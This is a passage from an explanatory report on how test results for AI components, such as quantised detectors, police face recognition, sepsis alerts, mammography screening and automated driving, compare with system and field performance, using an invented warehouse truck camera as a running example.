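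Results for object detectors are mixed. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector. Full 8-bit conversion lowered average precision on clean images by 2.7 to 7.2 points. Light noise lowered the smallest detector's score by 29% relative to clean images in 8-bit form and by 25% in 32-bit form, while blur lowered it by about 13% in both. Adding degraded images to the calibration set did not consistently improve results.

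Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that quantisation made some vision-language models better calibrated and more robust to noise, but worse under natural shifts and more reliant on spurious cues. They simulated the rounding instead of running the models on 8-bit hardware. *LoopQ* (2026) reports that, in tests of robot control models, one quantisation method lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points when the camera's viewpoint changed. General-purpose 4-bit methods caused no clear loss in two of the models. The software used to run a model also affected its robustness, independently of quantisation.

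Because these results vary so much, a provider can't correct the trained model's robustness score by a fixed amount. The maker of the hypothetical camera would have to repeat the dirty-lens test with the inference model. It would also have to check the operating threshold, because conversion can shift all the scores. If every score fell by 0.02, an unchanged threshold would produce more misses and fewer false stops. The developers should choose the new threshold using data outside the test set.

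### EASA's two models

EASA's concept paper for aviation distinguishes the trained model from the inference model. Applicants first specify how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, and set limits on memory, latency and worst-case execution time. They then identify each conversion step and the tools it needs, and check how the step affects the model's behaviour and performance. If an optimisation changes either, the developers must return to the learning process and verify the change there.

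EASA permits optimising the number format as long as this does not affect behaviour or performance. Rane's ResNet-50 would meet that condition if the tolerance for change applied to average accuracy, but could fail if it applied to individual answers. An assessor therefore needs to see the tolerance, and for a safety function it seems wise to set one for individual answers in each test cell.

After conversion, applicants repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness, because the earlier results came from a different program on a different computer. EASA expects the integrated component to be tested in at least two environments, one on the target hardware and one within its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. Applicants must also analyse how the training computer differs from the one used to verify the inference model, unless they verify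 all of the model's properties on the target hardware. Shin's Qualcomm case is a good argument for full verification on the target hardware, since the same file still reached 75% accuracy on an ordinary processor.

### Misses in consecutive images

A tracker is software that links detections from one image to the next, so that the system can keep following a person despite a single miss. Its benefit depends on whether misses occur independently. Suppose the invented truck's tracker loses a person after three misses in a row. With a 2.5% miss rate per image and independent misses, the probability of missing the person in any three consecutive images is 0.025³, or about 0.0016%. If a miss always persists, the probability is 2.5%, and the tracker does not help.

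The table also gives the probability of 14 misses in a row. The figure of 14 comes from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Three in a row | Fourteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (independent) | 0.0016% | Practically zero |
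| 50% | 0.6% | 0.0003% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Real detectors tend to miss the same object in consecutive frames, because the cause, such as a pedestrian's dark coat, is still present. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking methods assume independent detections, although detections close together in time are highly correlated. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of a system that failed to detect a vehicle in its own lane for about 16 seconds. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulated driving that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall share of detections did.

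The miss rate per image can also exaggerate the danger. Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They present the method as a way to find the errors worth studying, and say it does not replace tests in which the vehicle reacts.

The safety argument in *The missing link* (2021) is one way to connect the two levels. The paper defines which sequences of errors are hazardous, then uses a formula to bound the probability of each sequence from the errors in single images. The formula can differ between conditions, since rain may cause longer runs of misses than darkness does. To support such a formula, the maker of the invented camera would need to record continuous video in each test cell and measure how long the misses last.

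### Delay and braking

At 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), 200 milliseconds of extra delay adds half a metre of travel. Suppose the invented truck takes 300 milliseconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It travels 0.75 metres before braking and 2.08 metres while braking, for a total of 2.83 metres. If a person steps out 3 metres ahead, the truck stops just in time. With the extra 200 milliseconds, it needs 3.33 metres and hits the person at about 1 metre per second, even if the camera detected the person in every image.

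The delay can come from the tracker. Requiring three detections in a row before braking removes many false stops, but if the chip processes only ten images a second, waiting for the second and third detections takes 200 milliseconds. The score may not reflect this delay. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found that most of the video methods they tested largely preserved average precision but detected objects much later.

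Quantisation does not always make a model faster either. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit model ran about twice as fast as the 32-bit one on two processors, but took about 1.7 times as long on two others that lacked a suitable instruction. Another detector needed about a second per image, long enough for the hypothetical truck to travel 2.5 metres, because the compiler had left most of the work to a slow general-purpose processor.

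### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the product's real computer controls a simulated machine. For the invented truck, each cycle would have four steps:

1. The simulator calculates where the truck and the pedestrian are and creates the camera image.
2. The truck's own computer processes the image, with the inference model, threshold and tracker that it will have in use.
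3. The computer sends its braking command through the normal connection.
4. The simulator slows the virtual truck and calculates the next image.

This kind of test measures the whole delay, including time lost when the computer is busy with other tasks. Engineers can also create faults that would be dangerous on a real truck. For example, they can freeze the camera feed on a picture of an empty aisle and see whether the truck detects the fault or keeps driving.

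If the simulator sends images straight to the computer, the test bypasses the lens and sensor. Pointing the real camera at a screen tests them too, though a screen can't reproduce direct sunlight or the full range of distances. The simulated brakes may also stop the truck in a shorter distance than worn brakes would on a wet floor. The provider therefore still needs some tests with a complete truck and a dummy, and can use them to check the simulator's stopping distances.

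### The person who uses the output

If a person makes the final decision, the result depends on how well that person catches the system's errors. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the most lenient range of security settings and 21% of those from the strictest. Pairs that pass a stricter setting look more alike, so people also find them harder to tell apart.

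Stricter settings still let fewer false matches through overall. The strictest range in the study produced about a hundredth as many false matches as the most lenient, though the share that reviewers missed was about two and a half times as large. On these figures, about one-fortieth as many get past both the algorithm and the reviewers. But a provider can't assume that reviewers will do as well at one setting as at another. The reviewers also failed to accept a third of the correct matches, and at the strictest settings their false acceptance rate varied nearly twofold across four algorithms of similar accuracy.

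These figures describe people's ability to compare faces. The experiment did not measure over-reliance, because reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision. Edakoth and colleagues warn that showing it, as real systems often do, could make reviewers less likely to notice a false match. A provider can measure this effect by showing the decision to a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups.

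Over-reliance could cancel the benefit of the hypothetical camera. Suppose an attentive driver without a camera fails to notice 1% of the people in the truck's path, while drivers who have grown used to the camera's help fail to notice 50%. If the camera misses 2.5% of people, and its misses are independent of the driver's, then driver and camera both miss 50% × 2.5% = 1.25% of people, more than the attentive driver missed alone. If the driver stayed attentive with the camera, the figure would be 0.025%. Only a trial with drivers who have used the system long enough to trust it can show which figure is closer to the truth.

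### When a component score is enough

Developers can run thousands of images through the model alone overnight, so its score is useful for comparing versions and finding weak test cells. The score can also support a claim about the product's detection rate per image if the images come from the product's own camera and pass through the same processing, inference model and threshold as in use. Claims about stopping in time or about how drivers behave require a system test.

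The same distinction helps to decide what to repeat after a change. For the invented truck, an assessor could ask for the following:

| Change | Test of the component | Test of the system |
|---|---|---|
| New lens or exposure setting | New images in every test cell | Detection distance on the truck, including sudden changes of light |
| New chip or converter | Full test set on the new chip, with a comparison of individual answers | Delay under full load |
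| New operating threshold | New miss and false-alarm rates from stored scores | False stops and drivers' responses to them |
| New tracker rule | Replay of recorded video | Stopping distance and false stops |
| New brakes | None | Stopping distance |

System tests are too slow to replace the large test set. If a complete truck stopped in time in all 99 of 99 independent trials, the provider could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than 3% of such trials. It makes sense to use the component results to choose those trials, and to run many of them in the yard at night, with people whom the camera detects late or loses for several images in a row. Their failure rate would then describe the hardest cases, so the provider should not present it as the average for all encounters.

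## Field results compared with test results

An assessor approves a product based on its test results, which its performance in use can later confirm or contradict. Few products have both published test results and a published field record. Some of the best examples come from face recognition, medical software and automated driving, though the tests and field records often measure different things.

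### NIST's face recognition test and its critics

In NIST's face recognition test, the best known of its kind, developers' programs search for people among photographs of up to 12 million others. The best programs reach accuracies as high as 99.95%. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, argue that such figures say little about performance in the street, for three reasons:

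- The photographs are too good. Most are police portraits, and the 14% from service-desk webcams are still clearer than pictures of a moving crowd.
- The databases are too small, because some programs search hundreds of millions of faces on the internet.
- The people in test sets do not represent those whom the cameras scan. A British test that the police rely on included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children.

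The first objection has the best support, since most errors in the US government's checkpoint trials arose at the camera. How much the second matters depends on how the system is used. The system in a police van typically compares passers-by with about 2,000 pictures, which is a much easier search than those in NIST's tests.

Canmetin and colleagues also cite early trials by London's Metropolitan Police, in which reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches. That result is hard to compare with NIST's 99.95% because NIST's figure is roughly the share of searches that find the right person, while the police figure is the share of matches confirmed as correct. Some unconfirmed matches may also have been correct, since officers do not manage to stop everyone.

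NIST's test is a good way to compare programs, but problems arise when a buyer uses it to support a different claim. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) cites it as evidence that the live face recognition used by Essex Police, in eastern England, is fair. In NIST's test, the supplier's program wrongly matched between 0.05% and 0.11% of pairs of different people, depending on their sex and ethnicity. But the system in a police van compares each face with a whole watchlist of people the police are looking for. With 2,000 pictures on the watchlist and a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, about 86% of innocent passers-by would set off an alert. The police must therefore use a far stricter setting, and similar error rates between groups at NIST's setting do not show that the rates are similar at the police's setting.

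### The UK police database

British police also search for suspects after a crime, using pictures from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million photographs of people in custody.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test of Cognitec's facial recognition software. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold (minimum match score), the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

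| Operating threshold | Person present: correct match not returned | Person absent: false match returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate averaged 2.7% but varied widely between groups. It was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

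Each volunteer appears in several photographs, so the searches were not independent. NPL gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the 2.7%, which means the 3,914 searches are roughly as precise as 1,000 independent ones. Even so, chance cannot explain the gap between white subjects and the other two groups.

NPL's test conditions were easier than those in the field. The photographers retook blurred pictures, and most of the faces were large and looking at the camera. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the one used in the test. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of photographs, a rate of 0.2% in the test becomes about 19% in a search of 19 million photographs. The real figure could be quite different, because the national database contains a different mix of people.

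The software's error rate also depends on the mix of people the police search for, which is part of the operational profile. NPL recalculated its results for a threshold of 0.70 using the mix of people in arrest records instead of equal numbers from each group. The chance that a search for an absent person returned someone fell from 34% to 13%. White men's share of the top false candidates rose from 4% to 29%, and Black women's fell from 37% to 9%.

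The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the setting the police use. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false candidates are common. Trained staff must check every candidate, but NPL did not test how well they do so. The Home Office has bought a replacement program and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. One case cannot establish an error rate; to calculate one, the police would have to record how many candidates investigators later ruled out.

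### Four results for one supplier

Essex Police's vans use software from the company Corsight, which gives each comparison a score up to 100 and raises an alert at 55 or more. Four sets of results for Corsight's software differ enormously:

| Test | Who passed the camera | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| US government checkpoint trial, 2022 | Volunteers, counting only those photographed | 99.8% |
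| NPL, 2025 | People in recordings of five police deployments from 2022 | 89% |
| University of Cambridge, February 2025 | 188 actors | 50.7% |
| Police replay of a deployment in October 2024 | A real crowd | About 4 of 8 |

The American trial used an earlier version of the software and a different threshold, so the first row is not strictly comparable. NPL and Cambridge both tested at a threshold of 55. With 188 actors, the Cambridge figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of 38 points. Location could explain some of it, since in NPL's own test the software identified 93% of people at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% at Oxford Circus on another. Camera angles and covered faces may also have contributed. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) for 2 December, an ethics committee that advises public services in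 Essex suggested that the police bring both research teams together to find the cause.

The replay is the only one of the four based on real wanted people. On 19 October 2024 the system raised five alerts, one of them false. The police later ran the recording again with the threshold at 40, and the system raised alerts for the same five people and four more. Jennings reports that the four appeared to be on the watchlist, though the pictures were not conclusive. If all four were on it, the live system had found four of eight watchlisted people. This agrees with the Cambridge figure, but eight people is a very small sample, and the count would still miss anyone on the watchlist who scored below 40.

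The two research teams measured racial gaps of similar size, but only Cambridge called its gap statistically significant. Cambridge found that the software correctly identified Black people more often than white people, by about ten percentage points. NPL's rates were 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL found no significant differences at a threshold of 55, which means only that NPL could not rule out chance.

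Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, write that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people. The Cambridge study measured how often the cameras correctly identified people on the watchlist, so its result also means that they missed a larger share of the white people on it than of the Black people. Neither study found a comparable difference in false alerts.

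Essex Police stopped using the system in August 2025. Its documents give two reasons: the Cambridge results, and three false alerts in nine days. Jennings describes all four false alerts up to then:

- In October 2024, someone had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the full picture. The supplier changed the software to reject such images.
- On 18 August 2025, the software accepted an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, so the earlier fix had not worked, at least for this image.
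- On 23 August, the picture was better and the score was 55.19, just above the threshold.
- On 26 August, the picture was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and the score was 75.46.

Essex Police attributes all four to poor-quality images. But neither a filter for small files nor a threshold of 70 would have stopped the last one. The test data may be relevant, since children are the group Canmetin and colleagues found under-represented.

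### What the error rate is a share of

Police forces usually report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is much higher.

| Field record | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
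| Essex Police, up to February 2026 | 2,586,230 | 350 | 4 | 0.0002% | 1.1% |
| Essex Police, 19 October 2024 | 39,401 | 5 | 1 | 0.0025% | 20% |
| Essex Police, since April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Metropolitan Police's result is good by either measure, with 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077. The force reports in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

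The share of alerts that are false depends on prevalence, which here means how many wanted people walk past. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a railway police trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests. The false alert rate was at most 0.0002% per face, one of the lowest anywhere, but if there were no other alerts, every alert in the trial was false.

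National police guidance suggests that one false alert per 1,000 faces is acceptable. At that rate, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 3,000 false alerts in a year, alongside 2,067 true ones, and would still have met the guidance. A limit on the share of alerts that are false would protect passers-by better, but a force would need many alerts to show that it meets that limit.

Even the count of faces scanned can be unreliable. Essex Police's website reports 108,000 faces, while Jennings reports 2.59 million for the same 76 deployments and four false alerts. Using the smaller count makes the error rate 24 times higher. The larger count is more plausible, because a single deployment scanned 39,401 faces. The website also equates "less than 0.2%" with one false alert in 57,000 faces, although 0.2% is one in 500.

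The results since April 2026 come from a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The absence of false alerts in 353,000 faces is encouraging, but it does not yet show that the repairs improved the system. At the earlier rate per face, one would expect only about 0.5 false alerts, with a 58% chance of none. If the same share of alerts were false as before, one would expect two, with a 14% chance of none.

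Error counts by group also need to be compared with the number of people scanned in each group. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5.5% of the time. If a quarter were Black, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce such a result without any fault in the software.

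None of these field records includes the wanted people the cameras missed. The software deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds, and Essex Police told the ethics committee that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed (ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) for 20 November). The published record would be the same whether the force's roughly 350 true alerts represented 89% of the wanted people who walked past or 50.7%. The force would have missed about 43 people in the first case and about 340 in the second.

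### Sepsis alerts and retinal screening

An older medical case shows how a good test result can fail to carry over to the field. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the software raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

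Part of the cause was that Epic and the Michigan team defined a correct answer differently. Epic had developed the model partly with billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria for when sepsis began. The model also used doctors' orders, such as prescriptions for antibiotics, as inputs. An alert that comes after the prescription can count as a success in a test, even though the doctor already suspects an infection. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the software identified only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

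Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested the original version again and left out every prediction made after doctors had ordered a blood culture, a sign that they already suspected an infection. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing.

The second case is Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. In a 2019 study of stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the software found 97% of the patients who needed a referral, while human graders found 74%. That study used only photographs clear enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the software in 11 Thai clinics. It rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too poor, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected photographs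 had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

The test had left out a fifth of the work, so the image classifier had not necessarily become less accurate. In a later study at nine Thai sites, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the software found 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same photographs. It also correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without sight-threatening disease. A system that performs poorly in its first deployment may therefore still work later if somebody finds the cause.

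### AI-supported mammography

AI performed well in clinical use in the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In interim results, the procedure with software reduced reading work by 44%.

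To find out which cancers both procedures had missed, the researchers waited two years. A cancer that doctors diagnose between two screenings is called an interval cancer. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
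| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the column, which is 338 / 420 for the AI group. The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed mainly to show that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, and it showed this.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it is calculated from the total number of known cancers (420 with AI, 355 without), which depends on how thoroughly the radiologists looked. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

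This trial is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images because it measured the whole procedure, including the radiologists, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. It also used the screening programme's own patients, clinics and equipment. But it covered only one Swedish programme and one AI product, so a hospital with other mammography machines or less experienced radiologists would need its own check.

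### Disengagements, crashes and miles

California has long required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. It is tempting to rank companies by disengagements per mile. Lin and colleagues explain why this does not work: the state never designed the reports for comparisons, and the companies choose their own vehicles, routes and test strategies. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

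| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 8 in 800,000 miles | 1 in 200,000 miles |
| City centre | 40 in 200,000 miles | 80 in 800,000 miles |
| Total per million miles | 48 | 81 |

Company B's cars have half as many disengagements per mile as company A's both inside and outside the city, yet company B ranks lower because it does most of its driving in the city. A company can also reduce its count by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the tests more dangerous. Numbers from different years may not be comparable, since California has changed what companies must report.

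The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports, which are closer to actual harm but have their own problems. Several reports can describe the same crash, early reports may be incomplete, and some companies learn of more crashes than others because their cars transmit more data. The reports also don't include how many miles the cars drove, so a company with a large fleet can have more crashes even if its cars are safer.

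Exposure-adjusted studies divide the number of crashes by the distance driven. Kusano and colleagues (2024), who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of the company's driverless operation with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, roughly 80% fewer than the human benchmark of about 2.8.

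The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. The national figures that Kalra and Paddock used come to 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Kusano and colleagues count vehicles in crashes rather than injuries, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Someone who compared them anyway would conclude that Waymo's cars were hardly safer than human drivers. City traffic is more dangerous per mile than the national average, so Kusano and colleagues were right to use a local benchmark. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many. Under RAVE, a published checklist for such studies, authors should match the road types, places and operating conditions of the human and automated driving they compare.

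The study covers too few miles to measure how often Waymo's cars kill people. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.08 deaths in 7.14 million miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance is little evidence that the cars are safer. The study's results also do not apply to places where Waymo did not drive.

### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses field data to compare systems should first write an "evaluation contract". This is a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It has five parts, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented truck camera:

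| What the contract must define | Possible entry for the camera |
|---|---|
| The capability, and an outcome that represents it | Detecting people early enough for the truck to stop |
| The exposure | People who came into the truck's path, and not hours of operation |
| The operating conditions | Lit aisles, loading docks and the yard, with the share of each |
| How the data came about | Continuous video from randomly chosen hours, with a written rule for what counts as a miss |
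| Access, comparison and independence | A test laboratory chooses the hours and compares the new version with the old one at the same sites |

The most useful part of the proposal is that the contract starts with the claim, whereas evaluators often start with whatever the logs contain and look for a claim that fits. The provider therefore has to decide before the sale what the product will record. If a camera does not record how many people walk past it, nobody can recover that number later.

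The proposal is conceptual, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has yet tried it on a real approval. It sets no minimum for the quality of the evidence, so a provider could fill in all five parts with poor data. It is also meant for comparing systems, while an assessor usually has to judge one product against a fixed limit. Filling in the five parts would still reveal most of the problems in the police and driving records.

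### Confirming or withdrawing a declared accuracy

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. If a provider has reason to believe that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system under Article 20. The Act does not specify how much evidence is enough, so the provider needs a rule for deciding this, preferably written before the first product is sold.

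Suppose the maker of the invented camera draws a random sample of 2,000 independent encounters from customers' sites and has people check the footage. With a limit of 3% and 95% confidence in each direction, there are three possible results:

| Misses among 2,000 people | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 47 or fewer | The miss rate is below 3% |
| 48 to 73 | Undecided |
| 74 or more | The miss rate is above 3% |

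If the true rate is still 2.5%, the camera's result has only about a 37% chance of falling in the first row. An undecided result should therefore lead to a larger sample, not to a claim that monitoring has confirmed the declared figure.

If the result is bad, the provider can publish a worse figure, repair the product or narrow its operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding the yard. Without the yard, the camera's weighted miss rate in the original test would be (0.7% + 0.6%) / 0.9, or 1.4%. Excluding the yard would help only if customers kept their trucks out of it.

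A yearly sample can leave a fault unnoticed for months. A running total, called a CUSUM chart, reveals it sooner. To look for a rise in the miss rate from 2.5% to 5%, the provider adds 0.693 for every miss, subtracts 0.026 for every detection, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. These numbers come from the natural logarithms of 5 / 2.5 and 95 / 97.5. If the provider investigates when the total reaches 4, it will usually catch a doubled miss rate within a few hundred people, and while the rate is unchanged it will get a false alarm only once in several thousand people.

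Some changes should trigger a check without waiting for the total:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A new software version or image setting | Repeat the tests that it could affect before release |
| The yard's share of encounters rises from 10% to 15% | Recalculate the weighted rate, which becomes 3.05% and exceeds the limit |
| A customer wants to use the truck in a cold store | Test there first, because no existing result applies |
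| The truck hits someone, or nearly does | Study the recording and look for similar cases at other sites |
| The number of detections per hour changes sharply | Have people label a sample to find out why |

The Essex case shows the first and last signals. During the pause, the supplier changed the algorithm, and the smallest face the cameras would process rose from 50 to 60 pixels. If the new version is now in the vans, neither the NPL nor the Cambridge results apply exactly to it, and the larger minimum could make the system miss people farther away. The alert rate also rose, from one per 7,400 faces before the pause to one per 2,000 afterwards. The software may have improved, the watchlists may have changed, or more wanted people may have walked past. Only a new test with a known number of wanted people could separate these explanations.

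### When nobody knows the right answer

Monitoring is easy when the provider soon learns whether the system's outputs were correct. A parcel sorter's errors, for example, lead to complaints. With many safety products, the provider never learns of the most important errors unless it arranges to check for them.

One way to measure how many people on a watchlist a system finds in the field is to send people whose identity is known past the camera, as Cambridge did with actors. A police force could add 20 volunteers to the watchlist at every tenth deployment and count how many the system finds. The volunteers should be different each time. After ten of these tests, the force would have 200 results from real streets.

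Another way to measure misses is to replay recordings with a lower threshold. Essex Police keeps video for up to 31 days but deletes watchlists within 24 hours, so it has to plan a replay in advance and document why it is keeping the data. Privacy is a good reason to delete the faces of passers-by, but deleting them makes misses harder to measure. Keeping a small random sample for a short time seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the people who check it have no other use for it.

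In medicine, follow-up can reveal the missed cases, as it did over two years in the Swedish trial. Follow-up works only if doctors also track the patients whom the system cleared. If a clinic biopsies only the lesions that a device flags, it will rarely find the cancers that the device missed, and the recorded sensitivity will be too high.

A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. If a doctor treats a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the record may count the alert as false. Similarly, if the driver of the truck in our invented example brakes before the truck brakes itself, the record doesn't show whether the camera would have stopped it in time. The provider can keep the camera's software running in the background after the driver brakes, then compare the time of its first detection with the last moment at which braking would have prevented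 a collision.
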